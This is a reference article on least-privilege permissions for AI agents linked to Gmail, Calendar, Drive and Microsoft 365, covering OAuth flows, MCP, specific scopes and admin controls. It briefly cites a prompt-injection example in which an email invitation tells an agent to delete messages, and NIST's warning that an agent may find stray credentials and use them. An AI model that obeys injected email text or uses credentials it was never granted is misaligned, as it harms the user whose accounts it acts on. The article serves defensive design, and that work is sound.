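# Least-Privilege Permissions for AI Agents Connected to Email, Calendars and Documents

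## How an assistant gets access to a mailbox, calendar or document store

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can act on a person's accounts through connectors, software that links the assistant to an outside service such as Gmail, Outlook Calendar or Dropbox. An assistant with a connector works as an agent, choosing its own steps towards a goal and carrying them out with little supervision. A user or an organisation grants the permissions that determine what it can do. Least-privilege permissions are meant to restrict its access to what the work requires, so that a mistake by the agent does limited damage.

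Suppose a user asks an assistant to read this week's mail, find a free hour for a meeting that a colleague has proposed, and draft a reply. The assistant needs to list the messages that arrived since Monday, open the relevant ones, look up when the user is busy, and save one draft. It does not need to send or delete anything, move an appointment, or open mail from 2019. Whether it could do those things depends on the access granted when the user connected the account.

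### From the request for scopes to the API call

The crudest way to give software access to an account is to hand over the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The third party has to store the password, typically as plain text, and gets far more access than it needs, with no end date. The owner can revoke that access only by changing the password, which cuts off every other application too, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. Yet handing personal and work credentials to agents has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

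OAuth is the standard that replaces password sharing by letting a user authorise an application to act on an account without giving it the password. It defines four roles. In the example, the user is the "resource owner", the connector is the "client", Google's or Microsoft's sign-in system is the "authorization server", and the mail and calendar services are "resource servers". The language model has no role of its own, and the provider treats the connector and whatever drives it as one client.

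The usual version of the flow runs as follows.

1. The connector asks for scopes. It sends the user's browser to the provider's sign-in page with a list of named permissions, along with an identifier that the developer obtained by registering the application beforehand. Each scope covers a fixed set of operations, such as reading mail. The provider decides which scopes exist, and a connector can choose only from those.
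2. The user sees the consent screen. The provider confirms who the user is, shows the requested scopes and asks for approval. Approval need not be total: Google's guide to OAuth allows for users who approve some permissions and withhold others, and tells developers to switch off whatever features then lack access. The provider may also allow less than the connector requested. The set of scopes that comes out of this step is the grant.
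3. The provider sends the browser back to the connector with an authorisation code. The code opens nothing by itself. It works once, only for the connector that requested it, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes.
4. The connector exchanges the code for an access token. This exchange runs directly between the connector and the provider, and a connector that can keep a secret proves its own identity at the same time. The detour exists because browsers leak, for instance through their histories. A thief who finds an old code there has nothing, and the token itself never passes through the browser.
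5. The provider may issue a refresh token as well. An access token for a Google account works for an hour, as Willison notes in *Google OAuth for a CLI application*, and the refresh token lets the connector obtain new ones without bringing the user back. A new access token can have the same scopes as the original grant or fewer, never more.
6. The connector calls the service's programming interface, or API. To open a message, the model produces a tool call, which consists of the name of an operation and its arguments. The connector turns this into a request to the mail service and attaches the access token.
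7. The service checks the token. It must confirm that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. If so, the service carries the request out.

That last check does not depend on what the user asked the assistant to do. If the grant covers deletion, a request to delete a message passes even if the user wanted a different message deleted, or none. The user may have approved the grant months earlier, and approved categories of operation without seeing a specific plan of action.

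Many assistants now reach services through an MCP server, a program that lets agents use a service's operations through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. The authorisation flow is broadly the same as for a direct connection. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, identifies OAuth as the protocol's main way of authorising agents. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) finds that the protocol's July 2026 revision mostly clarifies how long-established OAuth practice applies to agents, though more parties are involved because one user may connect to several MCP servers, each with its own authorisation system and its own databases or services behind it.

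Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should request only the scopes they need and add others later, in a "step-up" request, when a task calls for more. If a server does not indicate which scopes to request, the client falls back to requesting every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but whether it is depends on the developer who wrote it. According to Tabata, clients should also keep the scopes they have already requested when they step up, so their access tends to accumulate over a long task.

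### Least privilege and programs that choose their own steps

Least privilege is one of eight design principles for protecting stored data that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that investigators would have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

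A conventional program can hold permissions it does not need for years without causing harm. A calendar widget may have permission to delete events but contain no code that deletes them, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. A reviewer cannot rule out deletions by an agent in the same way, because the agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on the wording of a request and whatever it finds in the mailbox. It might call any operation that its permissions allow. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting entire datasets or codebases. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which Alice asks an agent to check her email and copy events into her calendar, and the agent misreads the request and deletes sensitive messages.

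The same unpredictability makes least privilege hard to apply, because the principle presumes that somebody knows what the job requires, and what an agent needs becomes clear only gradually as it works. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". In the example, the colleague's message may refer to an agenda in a shared document, so the assistant would need to read a file that nobody had in mind. Zhu and colleagues observe that rules written in advance are rarely exhaustive and often make an agent less useful.

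Hostile text in an email can also steer an agent. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a film-night invitation that tells the recipient to delete the message after replying and to add that step to the plan. Narrower permissions also limit the damage from such attacks, but the focus here is on unintended actions with no attacker involved.

### Five ways to narrow a grant

A grant can be tight in one respect and wide open in another, so it helps to keep five kinds of limit apart.

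| Limit by | Setting for the example task | A mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read mail, read the calendar, save drafts | Deleting a message |
| Resource | Messages since Monday, one calendar | Quoting from an old, unrelated thread |
| Recipient | The colleague's address only | Addressing the reply to a stranger |
| Time | Access ends once the draft exists | A stray edit next month |
| Confirmation | The user approves each change | Anything the user spots in the prompt |

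OAuth scopes mainly limit access by action and by service. In an example from Google's guide, a token for Google Calendar gives no access to Google Contacts. Within one service, ordinary scopes are often coarse. According to NIST, concern about this coarseness led to Rich Authorization Requests, a newer OAuth extension that lets an application request permissions in much finer detail.

Restricting an agent to "this week's mail" is a resource limit, because it controls which messages the agent can open. The agent could still hold that permission for a year. A time limit controls how long the permission itself lasts. The one-hour life of an access token is a weak time limit, because a refresh token can renew access for as long as the grant stands. Google's *How user authorization works* notes that users can revoke their consent at any time, but they have to remember to do so.

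Recipient limits matter because a user cannot take back a sent message, while a deleted one may still be in the bin. A scope for sending mail permits sending to anyone. A recipient limit also restricts the arguments of the tool call, and might allow messages to colleagues at the same company and block all others.

Unlike the other limits, confirmation leaves the grant as wide as before but requires a person to approve a tool call before it takes effect. Zhu and colleagues described four practices in use in late 2025. When a user connected Claude to a custom MCP server, Claude showed the function and arguments of every tool call and waited for approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran low-risk operations by itself but required approval for high-risk ones such as network access. Connectors for Gmail or Slack in ChatGPT and Claude required approval once, when the user connected them, and then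 ran without further prompts. Agents that people assembled from their own tools had no confirmation step, and their builders often gave them more access than they needed because working out the right permissions was tedious.

A prompt for every call gives the best chance of catching a mistake, provided the user reads it. But an agent that asks too often trains its user to approve requests without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send approval requests to a victim's phone until the victim blindly approves one. This is a reason to save prompts for actions that are hard to undo, which in the example probably means sending and little else.

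### Where a limit sits

A limit can be set in the provider's token check, in the connector's list of tools, or in the instructions that the model receives. The choice makes a visible difference only when the model gets something wrong.

The provider checks the token on its own side, where neither the model nor the connector can alter the check. If the grant includes no scope for deleting mail, a deletion request fails, whatever the model produced and however badly the connector is written. However, the provider can enforce only the distinctions that its scopes make. For example, Gmail's scope for managing drafts also permits sending, according to Google.

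A connector can make up for some of that. Its developer can give the model a tool for saving drafts but none for sending, so a confused model that tries to send gets an error. The connector can also enforce conditions that no scope expresses, such as a list of approved addresses. However, the token the connector holds still permits sending. A bug in the connector or a leak of the token can expose everything the token permits, because anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. NIST reports that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find stray credentials and use them.

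Instructions are the easiest kind of limit to set and by far the most expressive. A user can write "never send anything without checking with me" or "leave my landlord's messages alone", and a capable model will mostly comply. But the same model interprets the rule and chooses the action, so whatever causes a wrong action can also make the model break the rule against it. Zhu and colleagues raise the same doubt about designs in which a separate model writes the permission rules for each task, because telling that model to follow least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will interpret the instruction correctly or consistently. Instructions make a bad action less likely, while the token check and the tool list can prevent it, as long as the software that enforces them works.

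A confirmation prompt can be enforced by the application or depend on the model following an instruction. If the application's own code holds every outgoing message until the user clicks to approve it, the safeguard still works if the model makes a mistake. A model that has only been told to check first can send a message without asking. The two arrangements may look identical on screen until that happens.

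### Excess permission

This reference uses its own notation to show how far a grant can narrow an agent's access. Let *G* be the set of actions that a grant permits and *N* the set that the task needs, where an action is an operation at the level of detail that the system can check, such as "save a draft" or "send a message". The excess is *G* minus *N*, everything the agent could do but has no reason to. In the example, *N* has four members: list messages, open messages, look up busy times and save a draft. If the grant also covers sending mail, deleting mail and editing events, those three are the excess.

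Now suppose that somebody removes a few actions from *G* and leaves a smaller set *G′*. Every sequence of actions that is possible under *G′* was already possible under *G*, so the worst sequence under *G′* cannot be worse than the worst under *G*. Write *H*(*G*) for the greatest harm that any sequence of permitted actions can do. Then

*G′* ⊆ *G* implies *H*(*G′*) ≤ *H*(*G*).

Sequences of actions matter more than single actions, because deleting one message may be a nuisance but deleting ten thousand may be a disaster. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how often it errs, which is much of its appeal for agents whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail.

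That claim is about the worst case, though, and removing a permission can still make accidents more likely. For example, an agent that can send mail but not save drafts may send a reply the user wanted to review first, even though the worst possible accident is no worse than before. Removing permissions in *N* also stops the task, and a user whose assistant keeps failing may lose patience and paste in a password, which replaces *G* with a far larger grant.

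A smaller *G* also does nothing to prevent mistakes inside *N*. If the user in the example wants the reply sent, sending belongs to *N*. The assistant could then write the right message, including salary figures the colleague asked for, but address it to the wrong Maria. Even if the excess is empty, the service delivers the message because the token is valid and its scope covers sending. A recipient limit helps only if the wrong Maria is outside the permitted addresses, and she may well be a colleague whose address is permitted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope, their own permission system, does not guarantee that the right tool call will have the right arguments.

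Finer permissions would turn some of these errors into excess, which a check can stop. If the system could distinguish between two contacts named Maria, sending to the wrong one would fall outside *N*. But someone would have to supply the correct address in advance, and finding it is often part of the assistant's task. Other errors stay inside *N* however finely the system describes an action. For example, an assistant might draft an email to the right person but propose Tuesday at three when the free hour is on Wednesday. It would have used only permissions that the user was right to give.

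Another difficulty is that *N* belongs to one task, while a grant usually serves many. A connector that can search, draft, send and file mail needs permission for all four functions. If the user asks only for a draft, the permissions to send and file are excess, so the connector can be over-privileged for that task even if it is not over-privileged for its functions. Google advises developers to request each scope when it is needed. For example, an application that saves events should not ask for calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar". An assistant has no such button, and it may need the calendar in the middle of a job, while the user is away from the screen. It must then stop to ask unless it requested access beforehand.

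## Google's scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive

Google divides access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive differently. Gmail's scopes separate kinds of operation, such as reading and sending, and most apply to the whole mailbox. Calendar's scopes also distinguish the user's own calendars from other people's, and one Drive scope covers only files that the app created or the user picked. The same assistant can therefore have narrow access to files and broad access to mail just because of the scopes Google offers.

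### What each Gmail scope permits

Google documents 14 Gmail scopes, and six of them matter most for an assistant. The descriptions in the table follow Google's developer help page *Requesting Minimum Scopes*.

| Scope | Can read | Can send | Can change | Can trash mail | Can permanently delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Labels and headers | No | Nothing | No | Nothing |
| `gmail.readonly` | All mail and settings | No | Nothing | No | Nothing |
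| `gmail.send` | Nothing | Yes | Nothing | No | Nothing |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts | Yes | Drafts | No | Drafts |
| `gmail.modify` | All mail | Yes | Drafts and labels | Yes | Drafts |
| `mail.google.com` (full access) | All mail | Yes | Drafts and labels | Yes | All mail |

The metadata scope, which Google added in 2016, lets an agent see each message's sender, date and subject line, but not its body or attachments. An agent with this scope can report that three clients are waiting for a reply, but it can't complete the example task, because the colleague's proposed meeting time is probably in the body of the message. `gmail.readonly` lets an agent read the body and attachments of every message in the account, but an agent with only this scope can't change anything, even to mark a message as read.

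A program with only the `gmail.send` scope can send mail but cannot read the mailbox, which suits a shop that emails receipts from the owner's address.

`gmail.modify` allows an agent to read, draft, send, label and trash messages, but not to delete them permanently without going through the trash. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so a user has that long to notice and undo a mistaken deletion. Subtler errors may do more harm in practice. If an agent archives an unread invoice, the invoice still exists, but the user has no particular reason to look for it.

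Full access lets an agent bypass the trash and delete messages permanently. According to the *Gmail API release notes*, Google added an operation in February 2016 that deletes many messages in a single request, so one bad tool call can destroy a large part of an archive. Google tells developers to request full access only if they need to bypass the trash. However, it is the only scope that works with IMAP and SMTP, the older protocols that general-purpose mail programs use. An assistant built on an ordinary IMAP library therefore gets permission to delete mail permanently, even if it only reads mail. Google says developers in this position should move to the Gmail API, which offers narrower scopes.

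The less common scope `gmail.settings.basic` deserves some caution because it lets an agent create and change filters. If an agent mistakenly creates a filter that sends a client's messages to the trash, the filter will keep working after the user revokes the agent's access, because it is part of the account's settings.

### Why a draft-only assistant can usually send

Google's short description of `gmail.compose` is "Manage drafts and send emails." According to the longer description in *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, an application can create, read, update and delete drafts, and send both drafts and new messages. The scope does not let an application read received mail, so an assistant that answers messages also needs `gmail.readonly`.

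An assistant meant only to write drafts therefore normally has permission to send. Its developer cannot avoid this by choosing a different scope, because Google offers none that allows drafting without sending. Google's *Method* page for creating a draft lists three scopes, any one of which is sufficient: `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and full access. The *Method* page for sending an existing draft lists the same three. Google does offer a scope for sending without drafting, `gmail.send`.

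Google also puts `gmail.compose` in a stricter review category than `gmail.send`. This surprised a participant in *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a forum thread about Pipedream, an automation service whose main Gmail app could send messages but lacked the scope to save a draft. The reason may be that `gmail.compose` exposes the drafts already in the account, while `gmail.send` exposes nothing. Still, the stricter category is odd if you think of saving a draft as more cautious than sending. Google's help page also gives conflicting advice. One line recommends `gmail.send` for applications that send mail and don't manage drafts, and the next recommends `gmail.compose` for the same applications.

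Since the token permits sending, the connector has to prevent it. *Gmail MCP Server*, the documentation for a third-party tool that searches mail and writes drafts, describes sending as "permission granted but not used by this server". Google takes the same approach with its own Gmail server for agents. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that most developers get a tool for creating drafts but none for sending them, although the scopes allow both.

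However, the user has already approved sending. If the developer later adds a send tool, the existing grant covers it, and Google has no reason to show a new consent screen. The user may still believe that the assistant only writes drafts.

An assistant that can change drafts can also destroy a user's work. Deleting a draft through the API is permanent and skips the trash, according to Apidog's *Gmail API*, a copy of Google's reference text. Google's *Create and send draft emails* explains that an application cannot edit the message inside a draft and has to replace it with a new one. An assistant that updates the wrong draft could therefore erase an email the user had written.

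Google may be adding a narrower scope. The page for the draft-creating tool in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists two further scopes, `gmail.drafts` and `gmail.drafts.create`, which do not appear in Google's list of Gmail scopes. Another version of the same page lists only the other three. The names suggest that the first scope allows an agent to handle drafts without sending them, and the second perhaps only to create them. It is unclear whether ordinary developers can request either.

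The `gmail.insert` scope may also let an agent create drafts without permission to send them. It allows an agent to place messages directly in a mailbox, and Google's release notes from March 2015 say that developers can give an inserted message the "draft" label. A developer would have to test whether Gmail then lets the user finish and send it like any other draft. An agent with this scope could also insert a message that nobody ever sent, and the user might take it for real mail.

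A simpler solution is to give the assistant no write access to Gmail. It reads the colleague's message and shows its proposed reply in the chat window, and the user copies it into Gmail. This takes a few clicks each time. A small advantage is that if the user presses "Reply" on the original message, Gmail fills in the address, so the assistant cannot pick the wrong Maria.

### Limits by label, sender or recipient

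None of the 14 documented scopes can restrict an agent to one label, sender, recipient or date range. The `gmail.labels` scope lets an agent create, edit and delete labels but gives no access to the messages under them.

Some Gmail API features filter by label, which can be mistaken for a limit on access. Since 2015 an application has been able to request notifications about particular labels only, but this controls which changes Gmail reports to it, while the token determines which messages it may open. Search filters don't limit access either. A connector can request only messages since Monday, but with `gmail.readonly` it could also request messages from 2019, and Gmail would supply them.

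Gmail add-ons, small programs that run in a panel beside the user's mail, come closest to limiting access to individual messages. Their scopes apply only to the message the user has open, and only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it. An assistant built as an add-on could read the colleague's proposal once the user opened it, but could not go through the week's mail by itself or work overnight. This limits what the agent can read, but the add-on scope for drafts still allows sending, as `gmail.compose` does.

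A user can limit an agent to mail from certain senders by creating a second Gmail account, setting a filter in the main account to forward those senders' mail there, and connecting the agent only to the second account. Google then enforces the limit, because a token for the second account gives no access to the first. Filters can also select mail by subject or by words in the text, which roughly substitutes for a limit by label. If the agent deletes a forwarded message, it deletes only the copy in the second account.

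The arrangement is clumsy, though. The filter forwards only messages that arrive after the user creates it, so earlier messages in a conversation are missing. Replies come from an unfamiliar address unless the user copies them into the main account. An overly broad filter forwards private mail to the second account without warning, and some employers forbid automatic forwarding.

Nor does a second account restrict recipients, so any list of approved addresses still has to sit in the connector.

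### Calendar: from free/busy to full access

Calendar offers finer choices. Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference list for programmers, has 17 scopes, and several of them limit which calendars an agent can access as well as what it can do with them.

The narrowest useful Calendar scopes cover free/busy information, which shows when somebody is available but not what their events are. `calendar.freebusy` covers the user's own availability. `calendar.events.freebusy` covers every calendar the user has access to, which could include a colleague's if the colleague shares it. This is enough for a working product, such as the free/busy version of Cronofy's scheduling service, which requests only each user's availability, list of calendars and basic profile information.

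`calendar.events.readonly` lets an agent read events on all the user's calendars but not change anything. The agent can see, for example, that Thursday's busy hour is an appointment at a fertility clinic. `calendar.events.owned.readonly` limits this access to calendars the user owns.

With `calendar.events.owned`, an agent can create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns. The broader `calendar.events` scope lets it do so on all the user's calendars, including a team calendar that the user can edit but a colleague or the department owns. An agent that confuses two weeks could then rearrange the whole team's shifts, whereas with the narrower scope it would mostly disrupt the schedules of its own user and any meeting guests.

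The full-access scope, `calendar`, adds sharing and the permanent deletion of whole calendars. Some applications request it for one minor function. Cronofy tells worried administrators that it needs the full scope for some operations, such as creating calendars, and that this is why Google's consent screen mentions permanent deletion. The company says it has no code that can delete a calendar. That is a reasonable answer for a conventional program, but it holds for an agent only if the connector has neither a deletion tool nor a general-purpose tool that forwards any request the model writes.

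An assistant that books meetings could work with less access. The `calendar.app.created` scope lets an application create secondary calendars and manage the events on them, but not access any others. With a free/busy scope as well, the assistant could check when the user is free and put proposed meetings on its own calendar, which the user sees alongside the main one. It could still book meetings by mistake, but it couldn't move or delete anything the user had entered. It also couldn't reschedule existing meetings, which is a large part of what people want a calendar assistant to do.

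### Drive: every file or chosen files

Unlike any Gmail scope, Drive's `drive.file` covers only the files that the application created or that the user opened with it, usually by picking them from a list. The main alternative for an assistant that reads documents, `drive.readonly`, covers every file in the user's Drive. It also reveals the names and email addresses of the people the user shares files with. Google warns in the consent text for this scope that a Drive may contain "financial records, medical reports, photos or tax info".

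`drive.file` is in most cases safer than `drive.readonly`, but it permits more kinds of action. Google's *Class DriveService.Scope* describes it as permission to "see, edit, create, and delete" the chosen files. An agent with `drive.file` access to three documents can alter or delete all three, while an agent with `drive.readonly` can read every file in the Drive but can't change any of them. In the notation introduced earlier, neither set of permitted actions contains the other, so the rule that a smaller grant has a smaller worst case doesn't apply.

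Google has no general scope for reading chosen files without being able to edit them, but it has made one exception for Google Meet files. The `drive.meet.readonly` scope, introduced in July 2024, lets an application read and download only files that Meet created or edited, such as recordings and transcripts (Google, 2024). An assistant that only summarises meetings can use this scope without access to the rest of the user's Drive.

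The full `drive` scope lets an application do nearly everything its user can, including deleting files, sharing them and removing other people's access. Less obviously, another Drive scope, `drive.scripts`, could be used to send email. It permits changes to the user's Apps Script programs, which are small automations that run inside Google's services. Google warns that somebody could alter a script that already has access to Gmail so that it sends mail.

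The file picker is the window in which a user chooses files for `drive.file`. In Google's version for desktop applications, it works like this:

1. The application opens Google's authorisation page in a new browser tab, requests `drive.file` and includes a setting that turns on the picker.
2. The user signs in, approves the request and sees a list of Drive files that looks much like Drive itself.
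3. The user selects a file, or several if the application allows it, and confirms the choice.
4. Google sends the browser back to the application with the identifiers of the selected files and an authorisation code.
5. The application exchanges the code for a token, and uses the token and the identifiers to open the files.

Google runs the file picker, so the application receives information only about the files the user picks. The picker's desktop version also doesn't let applications request `drive.file` together with any other scope, so users choose files separately from deciding on access to mail or calendars.

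An application can narrow the list to certain file types, or to particular files if it knows their identifiers. In the example, if the colleague's email contains a link to the agenda, the assistant could take the identifier from the link and open the picker with only that file showing. The user would then only have to confirm it.

However, an application with a suitable token can still read or modify files the user picked for earlier tasks. If a user picks two documents a week for a year, the connector will be able to edit about a hundred.

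Limiting access to a whole folder is harder. The picker can let users select a folder, but according to the Latenode forum thread *Can I restrict Google Drive API permissions*, Drive lacks true folder permissions. One participant suggests a workaround similar to the second mail account, which is to put the relevant files in a dedicated folder and share it with a separate account that belongs to the application. This is only forum advice, but it relies on Drive's ordinary sharing, which does work by folder.

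The main drawback of `drive.file` is that an assistant cannot use it to find a document such as last year's lease, because the user must first find and select the file. Under Google's review guidance, this limitation can justify requesting `drive.readonly` if the developer can show why choosing individual files does not fit the application. Many assistants are built largely to find things, so their developers have a fair case.

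### The example task under three grants

In the example task, reading the week's mail requires `gmail.readonly`, because the metadata scope excludes message text and no scope can limit access to this week's messages. Finding the free hour requires `calendar.freebusy`. Saving the draft requires `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending. The task needs Drive access only if the agenda matters, and then `drive.file` is enough.

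Real grants are often larger. For its own MCP servers, Google suggests `gmail.readonly` with `gmail.compose`, `drive.readonly` with `drive.file`, and a set of Calendar scopes that includes `calendar.events.readonly`. Together these make a reasonable "typical" grant, although an assistant that books meetings would also need permission to edit events. The table compares this typical grant with full access and with the narrowest grant that is enough for the task.

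| Grant | Worst mistake in mail | Worst mistake in calendar | Worst mistake in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad:** full Gmail access, `calendar`, `drive` | Permanently deletes a large part of the archive | Permanently deletes a calendar that a team relies on | Shares a confidential folder with outsiders |
| **Typical:** `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose`, `calendar.events.readonly`, `drive.readonly`, `drive.file` | Sends private correspondence to the wrong person | Mentions a medical appointment in a reply and sends it | Emails a confidential file to the wrong person |
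| **Narrowest:** `gmail.readonly`, `calendar.freebusy`, `drive.file` for one agenda, with the reply shown in the chat | Quotes an old private thread in the suggested reply | Reports a busy hour as free | Overwrites or deletes the agenda |

The broad grant lets an agent both delete mail and send it. Which mistake would be worst depends partly on the user. A freelancer may most fear losing ten years of mail, and a lawyer a single mistaken message to opposing counsel.

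Moving from the broad grant to the typical one prevents most of the destruction an agent could cause. The agent can still ruin drafts and picked files, but it can't delete the mail archive, the calendars or the rest of the Drive. The change limits disclosure much less, because the agent can still read every message, event and file, and `gmail.compose` lets it send what it has read to anybody. `drive.readonly` doesn't allow changes to files, and it becomes a way to leak documents only when the same agent can also send mail. Giving the Drive and Gmail connectors separate tokens doesn't prevent this, since the model can read text through one and pass it to the other.

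The narrowest grant removes that connection. The assistant can still put something embarrassing in its suggested reply, but the user sees the text first and has to send it personally. If `gmail.drafts.create` becomes available and only allows creating drafts, as its name suggests, the assistant could save the reply in the mailbox without regaining a way to send data out.

The user mainly loses convenience. They have to copy the reply themselves, and if the agenda matters, the assistant has to wait for them to select it. Free/busy information also hides details that a human secretary would use. The assistant can see that Wednesday at three is taken, but not that the entry is a gym class the user would happily skip.

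## Microsoft 365 and limits by mailbox, folder, site and recipient

Microsoft 365 combines Outlook mail and calendars with OneDrive, which stores each person's files, and SharePoint, which stores files that teams share on sites. Agents reach all of these through one programming interface, Microsoft Graph. Its mail permissions are about as coarse as Gmail's, and none can restrict an agent to one folder, sender or recipient. However, an organisation's administrator can set limits outside these permissions to keep an agent to one mailbox, one document folder or a fixed list of correspondents.

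### Acting as a user or acting alone

Microsoft Graph has two types of permission. A delegated permission lets an agent act as a signed-in user, and never gives it access to anything that user can't open. An application permission lets an agent act under its own identity with nobody signed in, and by default it covers the whole organisation. Microsoft illustrates the difference with `Files.Read.All`, which exists in both types. The delegated version lets an application acting for an employee called Tom read only the files Tom can read, while the application version lets it read every file in the organisation.

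A mistake can therefore affect many more people under an application permission. An agent that misunderstands "clear out the old newsletters" could delete one person's mail with the delegated version of `Mail.ReadWrite`, but everybody's with the application version. Only an administrator can approve the application version. Developers sometimes choose it because their agent has to work overnight, but a refresh token usually lets a delegated agent do that too.

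In the notation introduced earlier, let *P* be the actions that the agent's delegated permissions cover, and *U* the actions open to the account it signs in with. The agent can do only what is in both:

*G* = *P* ∩ *U*.

To narrow a delegated grant, the developer can request fewer permissions, or the organisation can have the agent sign in with an account that has little access.

### Drafting without sending

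Four permissions matter most for mail. The table follows the descriptions in Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*.

| Permission | Can read | Can create and change | Can delete | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Mail.ReadBasic` | Mail without its text, previews or attachments | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| `Mail.Read` | All mail | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| `Mail.ReadWrite` | All mail | Drafts and other messages | All mail | No |
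| `Mail.Send` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. An agent with `Mail.ReadWrite` can save a draft but not send it, while Gmail's scope for drafts also permits sending. According to *Outlook Semantic MCP*, by the software company Unique, the company's Outlook connector requests `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, and the user sends each draft from Outlook. If the model tries to send an email anyway, Microsoft's servers reject the request.

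Microsoft offers no permission for drafts alone, so an agent that writes drafts needs `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also lets it delete any message in the mailbox. An agent with only `gmail.compose` can't change or delete received mail. For an assistant that drafts replies, Microsoft's design is still probably safer for most people, because `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't allow sending, as `gmail.compose` does, and nobody can take back a sent message. A user with years of irreplaceable mail might reasonably prefer Gmail's design.

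An agent without `Mail.Send` can still cause email to be sent. If an agent with `Calendars.ReadWrite` creates an event and adds guests, Microsoft emails them an invitation that includes whatever the agent wrote in the description. An agent with `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` can create a rule that forwards incoming mail. A developer who wants an assistant that can't send anything has to leave out these two permissions as well.

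Until 31 December 2026, `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an agent change the subject, body and recipients of messages that have already arrived. An agent that confused its draft reply with the original message could overwrite the sender's text. From that date, an application will need a stronger permission, `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, and an administrator's approval to make such changes, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Drafts will stay editable under `Mail.ReadWrite`.

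Microsoft's calendar permissions are less fine-grained than Google's. The narrowest one Microsoft lists for a user's own calendar is `Calendars.ReadBasic`, which hides event descriptions and attachments. It doesn't reduce events to free and busy times, so an agent would presumably still see the title of a medical appointment.

### Who can approve access

Since late 2025, employees have been less able to connect an assistant to their work accounts on their own. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that, under the default policy, third-party applications would need an administrator's approval to access mail, calendars and Teams chats. Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) extended this requirement to contacts and tasks. Organisations with their own approval policies are unaffected.

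The change applies only to new approvals. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* gives the example of the scheduling service Doodle, which requests `Calendars.ReadWrite`. New users could no longer add Doodle without an administrator, but existing users could keep using it. A connector that was given too much access in early 2025 may therefore still have that access.

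Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* lists the permissions that need an administrator's approval under the default policy, and `Mail.Send` is not among them. An employee can therefore let an application send mail in their name, but must ask an administrator before it can read their subject lines. This makes some sense if the main worry is malicious applications that steal data, but less if it is accidents, where an unwanted message may do more harm than unnecessary access to the inbox.

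Microsoft's guidance on agents doesn't quite match the default policy. In its example, an employee called Alice approves an agent's access to her calendar so it can schedule meetings for her. Under the default policy, she would have to ask an administrator.

### Limiting an application to chosen mailboxes

Application permissions for mail are hard to justify if they always cover every mailbox in an organisation. When Microsoft (2022) introduced a narrower alternative, role-based access control for applications, it acknowledged that organisation-wide access leads to over-privileged applications. Administrators set up this alternative in Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook's mail and calendars.

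1. The administrator registers the application in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, and creates a reference to it in Exchange.
2. The administrator defines a set of mailboxes, usually with a filter on their properties. For example, the filter might select every mailbox with a certain label in one of its custom fields.
3. The administrator gives the application a role that applies only to those mailboxes, such as "Application Mail.Read".
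4. A test command then shows whether the role covers a particular mailbox.

Exchange itself enforces the limit. A booking agent with the "Application Calendars.ReadWrite" role for six meeting rooms could double-book those rooms, but couldn't read or change an employee's calendar.

The most likely mistake here is an administrator's. Exchange roles add to any permissions that the application already has in Entra. If *E* is what Entra permits and *R* is what the Exchange roles permit, then

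*G* = *E* ∪ *R*.

If an application already has `Mail.Read` for the whole organisation in Entra, adding a role limited to one mailbox restricts nothing until an administrator also removes the Entra permission. The test command ignores permissions from Entra, so it can report that a mailbox is out of scope while the application can still read it.

Changes also take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply, and the delay is longest for applications in active use. An agent that is deleting mail may therefore continue for up to two hours after an administrator narrows its role.

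### Limiting an application to chosen sites, lists and files

For files, Microsoft offers permissions with "Selected" in their names. `Sites.Selected` covers chosen SharePoint sites, `Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected` covers chosen lists or document libraries, and `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` covers chosen files or folders. They come in delegated and application versions.

Unlike most permissions, these give an agent no access when an administrator approves them. Microsoft explains that somebody must then assign the application a role on each site, list, folder or file. The role can be read, write, owner or full control. The agent also needs a token that includes the permission, and SharePoint refuses the request if any of these is missing. An administrator can later withdraw access to one folder, or revoke the permission and end all access that depends on it.

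In the example task, the agent could have the "read" role on the agenda that the colleague mentions, which would let it quote the agenda but not overwrite it. Google's `drive.file` scope can't guarantee this because it always includes editing. Microsoft's version also works for whole folders. Access to a folder extends to all the files in it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). This is convenient, but anyone who adds a salary spreadsheet to the folder also gives the agent access to it.

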